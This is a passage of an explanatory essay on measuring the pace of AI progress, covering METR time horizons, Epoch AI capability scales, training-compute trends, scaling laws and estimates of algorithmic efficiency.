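The steepness β and the horizon h are properties of the model. When t equals h, the bracket is zero and the probability is 50%, so h is the 50% time horizon. A model with h = 60 minutes and β = 1 should complete 88% of 15-minute tasks, 50% of one-hour tasks and 12% of four-hour tasks. Its 80% horizon, the task length at which its probability of success is 80%, is 23 minutes.

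This formula has almost the same form as the one for stitching benchmarks, with the logarithm of the horizon in place of capability and the logarithm of human working time in place of difficulty. METR measures or estimates difficulty in advance, while Epoch AI infers it from the scores.

A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take people about two hours, not to how long the model works. AI agents are typically several times faster than people on tasks they complete. The model's 50% success rate at that length is an average across tasks, and its chance of success can differ greatly from one task to another. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes in METR's original series. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

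### How fast the time horizon has grown

A review of METR's study on the blog emptysqua.re gives time horizons of two seconds for GPT-2 and 50 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a 1,500-fold increase, or about 10.6 doublings. The models came out six years apart, in February 2019 and February 2025, so the time horizon doubled about every 6.8 months on average. METR, which also used the models in between, originally reported a doubling time of about seven months in March 2025.

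In January 2026 METR released version 1.1 of its estimates, for which it enlarged the suite from 170 to 228 tasks and raised the number taking eight hours or more from 14 to 31. By then, version 1.0 also included models released up to November 2025. The table compares doubling times under the two versions, with 95% confidence intervals where METR gives them.

| Models released | Version 1.0 | Version 1.1 |
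|---|---|---|
| From 2019 on | 196 days (162–223) | 197 days, with old estimates for models before 2023 |
| From 2023 on | 165 days (129–211) | 131 days (107–161) |
| From 2024 on | 109 days | 89 days |

The close agreement in the first row is partly due to shared data. METR re-estimated only 14 of its 33 models. Re-estimating GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 would have required major changes to the software that lets models use tools, so METR reused their old values. The trend before 2023 depends entirely on these three models.

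When METR revised its task suite, its estimate of the doubling time since 2023 became a fifth shorter, even though the models had not changed. The estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while GPT-5's rose from 138 to 214 minutes. METR attributes the changes mainly to the new tasks and to random variation between runs, and thinks the new suite probably has a slightly different spread of difficulty. Revising the tasks can therefore change the measured speed of progress by as much as many claimed accelerations.

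The best models soon outgrew this suite too. In May 2026 METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported results on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. Public models reached horizons of up to 27 hours, and horizons doubled about every 3.6 months.

That is about half the original seven months, but that figure covers all the years since 2019. Version 1.1 had already given 4.3 months for models from 2023 on and 2.9 months for models from 2024 on. The November figure falls between these two, so it confirms the recent fast pace but isn't evidence of a further speed-up.

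### Why the slope is more certain than the level

Individual time horizon estimates are very imprecise. METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.5 was 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval of 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes (METR, 2026). METR calculates such intervals by repeatedly redrawing the tasks and attempts at random and refitting the curve. The longer task suite narrowed the interval for Opus 4.5 to between 2 hours 50 minutes and 12 hours 9 minutes, but the uncertainty grew again with the next model. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports an interval of 5 to 66 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. When a model completes most of the tasks, its estimated horizon depends on the few long ones it fails.

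Errors of this kind affect the doubling time much less if they are similar for all models. Suppose METR's testers were unusually slow and every task really takes half as long. Every horizon then halves, which moves the whole line down on a logarithmic scale without changing its slope.

*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's data with the uncertainty in human times included. Doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variation, but the horizons changed much more. Counting failed human attempts raised them by 28% to 47%, and a systematic timing error as large as the usual difference between people raised or lowered them by a factor of 2.3.

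An error in estimated task times that grows with task length would change the slope of the trend. Suppose the measured horizon rises from one hour to eight in a year, which is three doublings of four months each. If the eight-hour tasks really take four hours, there were only two doublings, of six months each. Such an error is plausible because people had completed and timed only 5 of the 31 longest tasks in version 1.1. METR acknowledges in its note that wrong estimates for long tasks could distort the apparent acceleration in 2025. Growth could also look too slow if METR gave the hardest tasks to its strongest testers, because those tasks would then look shorter than they should. ErnestScribbler could not test for this without more data from METR.

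The start of the series has a similar weakness. METR's note argues that it hardly matters whether GPT-2's horizon was half a second or three seconds. Calculated from GPT-2 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet alone, the doubling time would be 5.7 months in the first case and 7.2 months in the second. That difference is modest for six years of growth, and a line fitted to all the models would change less. The uncertainty would matter much more for an estimate of the pace from 2019 to 2022 alone.

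### Why one series is straight and the other exponential

Epoch AI's capability scores rise in roughly a straight line, while METR's time horizons grow exponentially. The difference comes almost entirely from the units. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* links the two with a formula fitted to models that appear in both datasets:

time horizon in minutes = exp(3.69 × C − 4.58).

Because C is in the exponent, adding a fixed amount of capability multiplies the time horizon by a fixed factor. A gain of 0.19 units doubles it, and a gain of one unit multiplies it by 40. If C rises by 0.55 a year, the horizon grows about 7.6-fold a year and doubles every 4.1 months. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* gives a doubling time of about five months in its main text and about four in a footnote. On a logarithmic axis, the time horizon also becomes a straight line, so the two charts look nearly the same.

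The next table compares horizons calculated from capability scores with METR's later estimates from version 1.1.

| Model | Capability C | Horizon from the formula | METR's estimate (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 1.60 | 3.8 minutes | 3.5 minutes (1.6–6.9) |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 2.22 | 37 minutes | 60 minutes (32–106) |
| Claude Opus 4 | 2.26 | 43 minutes | 101 minutes (58–170) |
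| o3 | 2.51 | 108 minutes | 121 minutes (74–201) |
| GPT-5 | 2.65 | 181 minutes | 214 minutes (117–480) |

The formula predicts time horizons well for the three OpenAI models. It underestimates both Claude models, and its estimate for Opus 4 falls outside METR's interval. This fits the benchmark data, where Claude models are better at coding than their overall scores predict, since METR's tasks are mostly software work. Across all the models in the comparison, capability scores explain 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the time horizon. The two series therefore support each other to some extent, but they share many models and both lean towards tasks with checkable answers.

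### Whether equal steps mean equal progress

Degrees Celsius form an interval scale because one more degree is the same increase in temperature anywhere on it. In the forum essay *General capability*, Lewis (2026) argues that AI has no such scale. He accepts that a model with a higher score is usually better, but argues that a small increase in score can make a model much more useful, while a large increase can make little difference. For a task such as making scientific breakthroughs, going from no successes to a few could transform the world, while a better success rate after that would matter less. Measuring how fast AI is improving, or whether it is speeding up, requires equal intervals, and Lewis concludes that existing measures can't provide them.

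The formula for stitching benchmarks shows that more data would not solve the problem. Replace each capability C with X = e^C and each difficulty D with Y = e^D. The predicted score becomes

score = 1 / (1 + (Y / X)^α).

C and X give exactly the same predictions, so no set of scores could show which is the right measure. But the choice affects how fast progress appears, because C rises in a straight line when X grows exponentially. From GPT-4 to GPT-5, C rises by about two thirds, from 1.60 to 2.65, while X nearly triples, from 5.0 to 14.2.

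The order of the models stays the same under every such change of axis. Ranks are enough to establish that GPT-5 is ahead of GPT-4 on these tests, and when a model first passed a given level. They also allow comparisons in calendar time. GPT-4o mini, a small and cheap model, scored 1.66 in July 2024, slightly above the 1.60 of the GPT-4 released in March 2023. That is a delay of 16 months, whatever units are used for capability. Similarly, one developer can be six months behind another even if nobody can say how large the gap in ability is.

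Ranks alone don't show whether models improved more in 2024 than in 2023. Counting new records doesn't help, because a developer that releases ten small updates sets more records than one that releases a single large update. Even the order of models can depend on the test. Claude and Gemini models, for example, rank in opposite orders on coding and image tasks.

Lewis's argument applies to claims about capability in general, not to narrower claims about task length, such as that it doubles every 3.6 months. Even for capability in general, an acceleration is more believable if it appears on several measures with different units, though this can't prove that equal steps on any of them are equally important.

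### Well-specified tasks and messy work

Growth on these tasks might not carry over to ordinary work. METR designs its tasks to be self-contained and precisely specified, with results that a program can check. It describes them as cleaner than most paid work, and compares the human times to those of a new hire or a freelancer who doesn't know the project. In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin quotes METR's own list of differences from real tasks: none of its tasks involve other agents, few require careful use of a limited resource, and very few have severe consequences for a single mistake. He concludes that the results provide almost no evidence about whether AI will soon replace large numbers of workers.

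METR agrees with much of the description. The agents it tested did worse on messier tasks, and their results dropped substantially when METR judged the work as a whole instead of running automatic checks. METR found similar exponential growth in time horizons in other fields, but the lengths of those horizons were very different. Time horizons for using a computer by looking at the screen were 40 to 100 times shorter than those for software tasks.

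A constant gap would not affect the measured pace. If horizons in messy work were always 32 times shorter, they would lag by five doublings, or 18 months at the recent pace, but grow at the same rate. The estimate of pace would be wrong only if the gap were growing.

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (November 2026), Naam argues that it is growing. Using data from AI companies on tasks their own staff gave to AI, he finds that the task length at an 80% success rate is about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. The OpenAI figure is higher than the company's own because he allows for ambiguous or impossible requests and for faulty tools. Estimates that convert ECI scores into METR-style horizons are 41 times longer than the Google figure and 33 times longer than the OpenAI one. He also finds that OpenAI's 80% horizon grew far more slowly from June to October than METR's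 trend would predict.

Some of the gap in level comes from differences in who is timed. An expert who knows a project may complete a task up to ten times faster than the outsiders METR times, so the same work counts as a shorter task inside a company. The multiples of 33 and 41 also compare company data with extrapolations from the ECI, and those extrapolations have their own errors. The claim about growth is more important, and it depends heavily on the choice of an 80% success rate.

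OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that agents' estimated success rate rose from 23% in March to 46% in October on research tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. A curve like METR's can turn these figures into approximate time horizons.

| OpenAI's internal research tasks | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Success on tasks of 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
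| Success on tasks of 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |
| Implied 50% horizon | about 50 minutes | about 2.2 hours |
| Implied 80% horizon | about 13 minutes | about 16 minutes |

The implied horizons are rough, because calculating them means placing each group of tasks at its midpoint on a logarithmic scale and extending the curve well below two hours. But they suggest that the 50% horizon doubled in about five months, while the 80% horizon was on course to double in about a year and a half. The same company can therefore show both the slow growth Naam describes and a fairly fast rise in success on long tasks.

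A likely reason is that success came to depend less on a task's length and more on its type. OpenAI's agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25% of those that involved writing code to run trained models. If agents often fail at some types of work, whatever the length, the 80% horizon stays short. Researchers may also give agents harder work as the agents improve, which would hold measured success down. In either case, OpenAI's data supports a large gap in level between METR's tasks and real research, and a smaller gap in speed at 50% success.

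METR's newer tests also include work that programs can't easily check. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Kinniment and colleagues still found that models improved on tasks that are hard to score.

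There is good reason to expect slower growth in work that depends on judgement, because developers train models by reinforcement learning on tasks that can be checked automatically. METR's note says any task a program can grade can become training material. Epoch AI likewise found accelerations concentrated in programming and mathematics, and warned that work with less checkable results may not have sped up as much. METR's doubling times are therefore strong evidence of the pace on checkable software tasks, but they probably overstate it for work that depends on judgement.

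### How much of 2017 to 2022 the two scales cover

METR's trend for 2017 to 2022 is based on three models, GPT-2 (2019), GPT-3 (2020) and GPT-3.5 (2022). There is no estimate for 2017 or 2018, and neither the original transformer nor BERT could have attempted a software task. GPT-2's two-second horizon comes from tasks that take a person at most 30 seconds. The doubling time was about 7.3 months from GPT-2 to the March 2023 GPT-4, which had a horizon of 3.5 minutes in METR's version 1.1. That matches the long-run trend, but three models are too few to tell whether growth was steady within the period.

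The stitched scale is even less useful here, since the oldest model in the list of example scores in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* is that same GPT-4. The method could cover earlier models that have enough results, because its benchmarks include several used before 2023, such as LAMBADA, SuperGLUE and MMLU.

Used in reverse, the formula that links the two scales gives a very rough estimate of capability from time horizon. GPT-2's two-second horizon corresponds to a capability of about 0.3, which implies growth of about 0.3 units a year up to GPT-4, compared with 0.55 in Epoch AI's data. If GPT-2's horizon was instead half a second, the growth estimate rises to 0.4 units a year. The formula also may not hold for models as weak as GPT-2. Neither scale includes ImageNet or AlphaFold 2, so neither estimate reflects the period's advances in image recognition and protein structure prediction.

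## Training compute as a measure of pace

Benchmark scales and time horizons provide little information about 2017 to 2022, but estimates of training compute cover the whole period. Researchers can make these estimates from published details for most of the important models, and the unit, one arithmetic operation, stays roughly the same from year to year.

### Two ways to estimate compute

The first method counts operations. For each token, a network with N parameters uses each parameter in about one multiplication and one addition, so making a prediction takes about 2N operations. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about 4N more. The total is about 6N operations per token, which gives the rule C ≈ 6ND for the compute needed to train on D tokens.

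The second method starts from the hardware:

C = number of chips × training time × peak speed × utilisation.

Utilisation is a chip's actual speed as a share of its peak speed. It stays well below 100% because chips wait for data from memory and from each other. Epoch AI's *Estimation* gives 30–50% as typical for large training runs, and Epoch AI's *Estimating training compute of deep learning models* cites 25% for GPT-3.

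The larger of the two original transformers from 2017 had 213 million parameters and trained for 300,000 steps of 25,000 tokens each, or 7.5 billion tokens in total. Training took three and a half days on eight chips, each with a peak speed of about 9.5 trillion operations per second.

| Method | Calculation | Operations |
|---|---|---|
| Layer-by-layer count | 3 × 3.1 × 10⁸ per token × 7.5 × 10⁹ tokens | 7.0 × 10¹⁸ |
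| Rule of thumb, 6ND | 6 × 2.13 × 10⁸ × 7.5 × 10⁹ | 9.6 × 10¹⁸ |
| Chips and time, 33% utilisation | 8 × 302,400 s × 9.5 × 10¹² × 0.33 | 7.6 × 10¹⁸ |

The rule of thumb overestimates the compute here because about 62 million of the parameters are in tables that turn words into lists of numbers, and looking something up in a table takes no arithmetic. In a model the size of GPT-3, such tables hold a tiny share of the parameters, so the rule is much more accurate.

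The close match between the first and third rows is partly luck. The hardware method gives 5.7 × 10¹⁸ with a utilisation of 25% and 11.5 × 10¹⁸ with 50%. A factor of two either way is a reasonable estimate of the error for a well-documented model.

The error is much larger for models whose developers publish little. Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4, 2.1 × 10²⁵ operations, is based on second-hand reports. For its most speculative estimates, Epoch AI allows for an error of a factor of about 31 in either direction. It estimates the compute of some closed models from their benchmark scores, a method that was off by a factor of 2.2 on average when Epoch AI tested it on models with known compute. Estimates made this way can't be used as evidence that compute raises benchmark scores, because the method already assumes that it does.

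As with time horizons, such errors affect the estimated growth rate less than the estimated amount of compute. If compute doubles every six months for five years, a threefold error in the first or last estimate changes the estimated doubling time to 5.2 or 7.1 months, depending on the direction of the error.

### "AI and Compute" and its 3.4-month doubling

OpenAI's *AI and compute* (Amodei and Hernandez, May 2018) reported that the compute used in the largest training runs had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012, growing more than 300,000-fold in total. This is the best-known claim about the growth of compute, and it is a good test of how much can be concluded from a short period of data.

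OpenAI based the trend on 15 systems. The first was AlexNet, an image-recognition network from 2012, and the one that used the most compute was AlphaGo Zero, a DeepMind program from October 2017 that learned Go by playing against itself. OpenAI chose results that were fairly well known, had used a lot of compute for their time and came with enough detail to estimate that compute. It listed the original transformer separately, as one of several important results that had needed only modest compute.

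In *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning*, Sevilla, Heim and colleagues (2022) compiled a much larger dataset of 123 notable systems from 1952 to 2022. They found that training compute doubled about every six months from 2010 on, but about every ten months for the largest models since late 2015. Over five years, the first rate multiplies compute by about 1,000 and the second by about 64.

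| Doubling time | Growth per year | Growth over five years |
|---|---|---|
| 3.4 months (OpenAI) | 11.5 times | about 205,000 times |
| 6 months (Sevilla and colleagues) | 4 times | about 1,000 times |
| 10 months (largest models only) | 2.3 times | 64 times |
| 24 months (Moore's law) | 1.4 times | 6 times |

Extrapolating from AlphaGo Zero at OpenAI's rate gives about 10²⁹ operations for the largest model of March 2023, when GPT-4 came out. That is roughly 5,000 times Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4, a gap far larger than any plausible error in the estimate. OpenAI hadn't made that forecast, though. It wrote that it would be a mistake to be confident the trend would end in the short term, and that cost would eventually limit it.

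### How the end date and the choice of models made the difference

When Sevilla and colleagues restricted their own data to OpenAI's period, they had 31 systems rather than 15 and got nearly the same answer. This suggests that OpenAI's result was not due to its small sample.

| Systems included | Period | Number | Doubling time (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | September 2012 – December 2017 | 31 | 3.7 months (2.8–6.2) |
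| All | December 2017 – February 2022 | 62 | 4.5 months (3.3–7.1) |
| All | September 2012 – February 2022 | 93 | 5.7 months (4.9–6.8) |
| Largest only | September 2015 – December 2017 | 7 | 3.0 months (2.1–3.5) |
| Largest only | December 2017 – February 2022 | 15 | 8.7 months (5.4–14.6) |

So OpenAI described its window about right, and the window was unrepresentative.

The first three rows show faster growth in each half than over the whole ten years because the fitted trend drops between the halves, which flattens the line fitted to the full period. The line for the first half ends at about 10²¹ operations, and the line for the second starts at about 5 × 10¹⁹, twenty times lower. A handful of giant systems near the end of 2017 pulled up the end of the first line, and the typical notable system that followed was much smaller. Without the largest models, the drop is about fivefold. Anyone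 who had data from only one of the halves would have overestimated the longer trend.

Two DeepMind systems, AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero, cause much of the difficulty in measuring how fast training compute grows among the largest models. They make growth look fast if they come at the end of a series and slow if they come near the beginning. In its 2024 update, Epoch AI defined frontier models as those among the ten largest by training compute at release. It found that growth in their training compute slowed around 2018, to 3.3 times a year with the two AlphaGo systems included and 4.2 times without them.

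Epoch AI prefers to leave systems such as AlphaGo Zero out of the trend, arguing that most of their compute went into simulating games to produce training data. This argument is reasonable but much easier to make in hindsight, because in May 2018 AlphaGo Zero looked like the newest point on the trend line.

Sevilla and colleagues dealt with the same problem by splitting the data into regular and large-scale models, each with its own trend. They favour this reading partly because the largest projects had exceptional budgets. They admit that they first picked out the large-scale models by eye and then set a threshold to match, and that they aren't confident in the distinction. They suggest possible reasons why the largest models grew more slowly, including the chip shortage of 2020 to 2022, the difficulty of running thousands of chips together, limited budgets, and large models that companies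 never disclosed.

For the first years after the transformer, the measured growth rate of training compute depends heavily on which models are compared. From the original transformer in June 2017 to GPT-3 in May 2020, compute rose about 43,000-fold, doubling every 2.3 months. But Sevilla and colleagues cite an estimate that GPT-3 used only 1.5 times as much compute as AlphaGo Zero, which implies a doubling time of about four and a half years.

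Both calculations are correct. Language models began the period far behind the largest systems in other fields and caught up around 2020. Epoch AI found that the training compute of notable language models grew 9.5-fold a year from June 2017 to May 2024. Among the ten largest, growth slowed to about fivefold a year around the middle of 2020. The rapid growth in these years was therefore partly a one-time effect of catching up.

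### Growth since 2020

Growth has been steadier in later years. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, the training compute of frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020 (90% confidence interval: four- to sixfold), doubling every 5.2 months. Epoch AI puts the largest known run, for xAI's Grok 4, at about 5 × 10²⁶ operations. That is about 1,700 times the compute used to train GPT-3.

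The trend also fits models released before anyone had calculated it reasonably well. Starting from GPT-3, growth of four- to fivefold a year gives between 1 and 3 × 10²⁵ operations by March 2023, and GPT-4 used an estimated 2 × 10²⁵. This isn't a fair test of a forecast, because Epoch AI included GPT-4 in the data it used to calculate the rate. Using only models from before GPT-3, Epoch AI found growth of 3.2-fold a year for notable models and 6.9-fold for frontier models. Those rates would have given a wide range, from about 8 × 10²⁴ to 7 × 10²⁵, that includes the estimate for GPT-4.

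Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) warns that data on closed frontier models is limited after early 2025, so the fivefold figure mainly describes the five years before then. More recent evidence comes from AI companies' total capacity. OpenAI's data centres drew 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023 and 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI's computing power grew about 17-fold in those two years, or fourfold a year.

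However, total capacity is different from the compute used in a single training run. In 2025 OpenAI used about half of its capacity to serve users. Even within research and development, most compute in 2024 went to experiments rather than final training runs, and most historical series count only the final run.

A company's best model is also less reliably the one with the largest training run. Each GPT model up to GPT-4 used roughly 100 times as much compute as the one before. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports that GPT-5 broke this pattern. Following it would have required about 10²⁷ operations for GPT-5's initial training on text. GPT-5 still scored well above GPT-4.5, OpenAI's earlier attempt at a much larger model, on the stitched benchmark scale.

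### What ten times more compute buys

Training compute is an input, and a large amount of it can produce a modest result. AlphaGo Zero used more than 20,000 times as much compute as the original transformer, which had far more influence on the field. Estimating the pace of progress from compute requires knowing how much each increase improves performance.

For language models, a scaling law gives part of the answer. Hoffmann and colleagues, who trained Chinchilla, fitted this formula to the losses of several hundred models:

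L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β.

E is the loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and data, because text is never fully predictable. The second term is the extra loss from having too few parameters, and the third is that from having too little data. The fitted values were E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28.

For Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens, the formula gives

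L = 1.69 + 0.083 + 0.163 = 1.937.

The formula gives 1.993 for Gopher, which had four times the parameters but only 300 billion tokens. Gopher's third term is 0.251, so its shortage of data hurt it more than its size helped.

Now suppose that a developer has ten times Chinchilla's compute and increases both parameters and data by √10, or about 3.2 times.

| Compute relative to Chinchilla | Loss | Gain in loss | Loss above the floor E | Perplexity |
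|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.937 | | 0.247 | 6.9 |
| 10 | 1.865 | 0.072 | 0.175 | 6.5 |
| 100 | 1.814 | 0.051 | 0.124 | 6.1 |
| 1,000 | 1.778 | 0.036 | 0.088 | 5.9 |

With the best split between parameters and data, the loss above the floor shrinks in proportion to C^(−0.154), where 0.154 is αβ/(α + β). Each tenfold increase in compute therefore removes about 30% of this part of the loss, so steady exponential growth in compute brings smaller and smaller absolute reductions.

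Over five years, OpenAI's rate gives 200 times as much compute as the six-month rate. By the formula, OpenAI's rate would remove about 85% of the loss above the floor, and the six-month rate about 65%. Two people could therefore disagree wildly about doubling times and still expect fairly similar models. This calculation assumes that methods stayed fixed, but they changed, and separating the contribution of better algorithms needs different evidence.

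A small drop in loss, such as from 1.94 to 1.86, can reflect a large gain in ability, because loss is an average over all tokens and most of them are easy. Suppose a text has 1,000 tokens, ten of which are the crucial steps of a calculation. If a model's probability for each of those ten rises from 1% to 90%, the average loss falls by only 0.045, less than the gain from the first tenfold increase in the table. Yet the model goes from almost never getting the calculation right to getting it right about a third of the time. The same fall in loss, spread evenly over the text, would raise the probability of every token by less than 5% of its value, which few users would notice. Equal steps in loss, like equal steps on benchmark scales, can therefore correspond to very unequal gains in useful ability.

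### Whether the spending could continue

Soon after OpenAI's analysis appeared, Carey (2018) asked in *Interpreting AI compute trends* how long such growth could last. According to *On AI and Compute*, which summarizes Carey's analysis, the compute used in the largest experiments was growing 4 to 12 times faster than the compute a dollar buys, so companies were driving the trend by spending more. Garfinkel, in *Reinterpreting "AI and Compute"*, pointed out that data many people took as a sign that very capable systems would arrive soon could also support the opposite view. If progress depends on budgets that multiply every year, it should slow when the budgets stop growing.

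Growth in compute equals growth in spending multiplied by growth in performance per dollar. If compute grows 11.5-fold a year and performance per dollar grows 1.4-fold, spending has to grow about eightfold a year. OpenAI estimated that the largest runs of 2018 used hardware worth a few million dollars, and that the world's yearly hardware budget was $1 trillion. Starting from $5 million, spending on the largest run would reach that budget in under six years, around the beginning of 2024.

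The argument was right about the 3.4-month doubling, which had ended by the time people were debating it. It has so far been a poor forecast for the slower growth that followed.

The critics' view that compute has grown mainly because of higher spending still fits the data. Since 2020, training compute has grown fivefold a year and the cost of training 3.5-fold, so spending accounts for nearly four fifths of the growth on a logarithmic scale. Chips improved much more slowly. Epoch AI finds that their performance per dollar rose 49% a year from 2023, but in bursts, with almost no gain until the middle of 2024. Three years at that average rate would have given developers with a fixed budget 3.3 times as much compute, compared with 125 times as much at fivefold growth a year.

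The argument underestimated how far spending could rise. *Major AI Compute Spending and Infrastructure Race* relays testimony by OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, that the company spent $30 million on compute in 2017 and expected to spend $50 billion in 2026. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* puts Anthropic's spending at $433 million in all of 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone. These sums include the cost of serving users, so they overstate the growth in spending on training. Serving users also brings in revenue, which is part of the reason the growth could continue. In 2018 the largest training runs were research projects with little to sell, but by 2026 the companies behind them had tens of billions of dollars in annual sales.

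Borrowing has increased spending further. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) identifies nearly $50 billion of debt financing a building programme that Anthropic announced when its annualised revenue was below $9 billion. Broadcom or Google promised most of the lenders to cover part of their losses if the payments stopped, but investors lent $4.5 billion without such a promise, at a higher interest rate. Epoch AI concludes that financing is unlikely to be the next limit on growth.

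That conclusion covers only the near term, and other figures are less reassuring. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) projects that the largest cloud companies will invest $770 billion in 2026 and over $1 trillion in 2027. In June, Epoch AI expected this investment to exceed the companies' operating cash flow before the end of 2026. Growth in the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has already slowed, from about sixfold in 2023 to 2.5-fold a year since 2024.

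Frontier developers have increased their compute faster than the chip supply has grown by taking a larger share of it. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic together used 15–20% of the world's operating AI compute at the end of 2025. If they start at 20% and their compute grows fourfold a year while the total grows threefold, their share reaches about 80% within five years. After that, their compute can grow only as fast as the total. Sustaining fourfold growth would then require investment to rise about 2.7-fold a year, even if chips keep improving by 49% a year. At that rate, investment of $1 trillion in 2027 would grow to about $19 trillion in 2030, or 15–20% of the world's current annual economic output.

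Epoch AI thinks such growth is feasible only if AI greatly speeds up the economy. The length of training runs is another limit. Longer runs have supplied about a third of the growth in compute since 2018, and Epoch AI expects that an end to this trend could slow growth after 2027, unless developers use more chips to compensate. Neither limit implies a sudden stop, since even constant investment adds to the stock of chips every year.

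## Estimating how much algorithms improved

AI methods changed a great deal between 2017 and 2022, so researchers also try to estimate how much of the improvement came from better designs, training procedures and data. They usually express this as compute saved, so that they can compare the gains from better methods and from bigger training runs in the same unit.

### Compute-equivalent gain and effective compute

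Suppose a language model built with 2017 methods needs 8 × 10²⁰ operations to reach a certain loss, and one built with 2019 methods needs 2 × 10²⁰. The newer methods have a compute-equivalent gain of 4, because a developer who kept the old ones would need four times as much compute for the same result.

Effective compute is training compute multiplied by the gain in efficiency since a reference year. If the developer in the example also uses ten times as much compute in 2019 as in 2017, effective compute grows 40-fold. On a logarithmic scale, better methods account for ln 4 / ln 40, or 38%, of that growth.

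A new method's efficiency gain may differ between small and large training runs. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) therefore defines the gain as a function f(C), where the new method needs compute C / f(C) to match the old method with compute C. A single number describes the innovation only if f is constant. If f changes with C, the innovation is scale-dependent, and a figure measured on small models can be badly wrong for large ones.

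Hernandez and Brown (2020) made an early estimate of growth in effective compute in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*. They multiplied OpenAI's figure for growth in the largest training runs from 2012 to 2018, 300,000-fold, by a 25-fold gain in efficiency to get a 7.5-million-fold increase, which they call speculative. The efficiency gain comes from small image classifiers, but the largest runs of 2018 included systems that played games, so multiplying the two figures means assuming that efficiency improved about equally in both.

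### Retraining models to the same score

The most direct way to measure how much algorithms improved is to train old and new models to the same score and compare the compute they used. Hernandez and Brown used the score of AlexNet, an image-recognition network from 2012. In their own training run, AlexNet reached 79.1% top-5 accuracy on ImageNet. They then trained newer networks from scratch, mostly with public code, and counted the operations each needed to reach that accuracy.

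| Network | Saving from fewer passes through the data | Saving per pass | Total saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| GoogLeNet | 11 | 0.38 | 4.3 |
| MobileNet v1 | 8.2 | 1.35 | 11 |
| ShuffleNet v2 | 4.5 | 5.5 | 25 |
| EfficientNet-b0 | 22 | 2.0 | 44 |

EfficientNet-b0, from 2019, needed four passes through the images, compared with 90 for AlexNet, and each pass took half as many operations. Together, these changes reduced the computation by a factor of 44 over seven years, which means efficiency doubled about every 16 months. Moore's law would have given a factor of 11 over the same period.

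Retraining removes much of the guesswork, but some choices still affect the result. AlexNet had almost reached its final accuracy after 62 passes through the training data, and if its developers had stopped there, the gain would have been 30-fold rather than 44-fold. Hernandez and Brown also made the size of each adjustment shrink more smoothly during training, which often raised the measured efficiency of newer networks two- to fourfold without changing their final accuracy much. The choice of target accuracy mattered less than they had feared. When the target was the higher accuracy of ResNet-50, a 2015 network, efficiency doubled every 17 months. Efficiency rose much faster in translation, doubling every four to six months.

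The method also leaves out the gain from reaching a level of performance for the first time. No earlier system had matched AlexNet, so nobody knows how much compute 2011 methods would have needed to do so. Hernandez and Brown think the omitted gain is large and that the factor of 44 probably underestimates progress in image classification.

A public contest now applies the same idea to language models. In the nanoGPT speedrun, described by METR (2026), participants train a small model to a fixed loss as fast as possible on eight graphics processors. Some entries have proved useful at much larger scale. For example, developers of the large models GLM-4.5 and Kimi K2 adopted Muon, a procedure for adjusting parameters. But the contest measures time, and training can become faster without using fewer operations, as the forum post *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress* points out. Record times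 therefore reflect both better algorithms and better use of the chips.

### The statistical method, step by step

Because retraining hundreds of language models would be very expensive, Ho and colleagues estimated progress from results that developers had already published. They collected over 400 language models tested on two sets of Wikipedia text and on Penn Treebank, which is largely newspaper text. They needed each model's perplexity, publication date, number of parameters and amount of training data, and had all four for 231 models from 2012 to 2023. They used at most three models from any one paper, which removed about 50 more.

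They then added time to the Chinchilla scaling law. If methods improve steadily, a model with N parameters in year Y performs like an older model with more parameters, and the same holds for its D tokens of data. The formula becomes

L = E + (A / N^α) · e^(−a(Y − Y₀)) + (B / D^β) · e^(−b(Y − Y₀)),

where Y₀ is a reference year. The coefficients a and b give the speed at which the two terms shrink each year when model size and data stay fixed.

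To turn b into a doubling time, ask how long it takes until the same data does the work of twice as much. Doubling the data divides the third term by 2^β, and T years of progress divide it by e^(bT). Setting the two equal gives

T_D = (β / b) · ln 2, and likewise T_N = (α / a) · ln 2.

Compute is proportional to N × D, so the growth rates of effective parameters and effective data add up:

1 / T_C = 1 / T_N + 1 / T_D.

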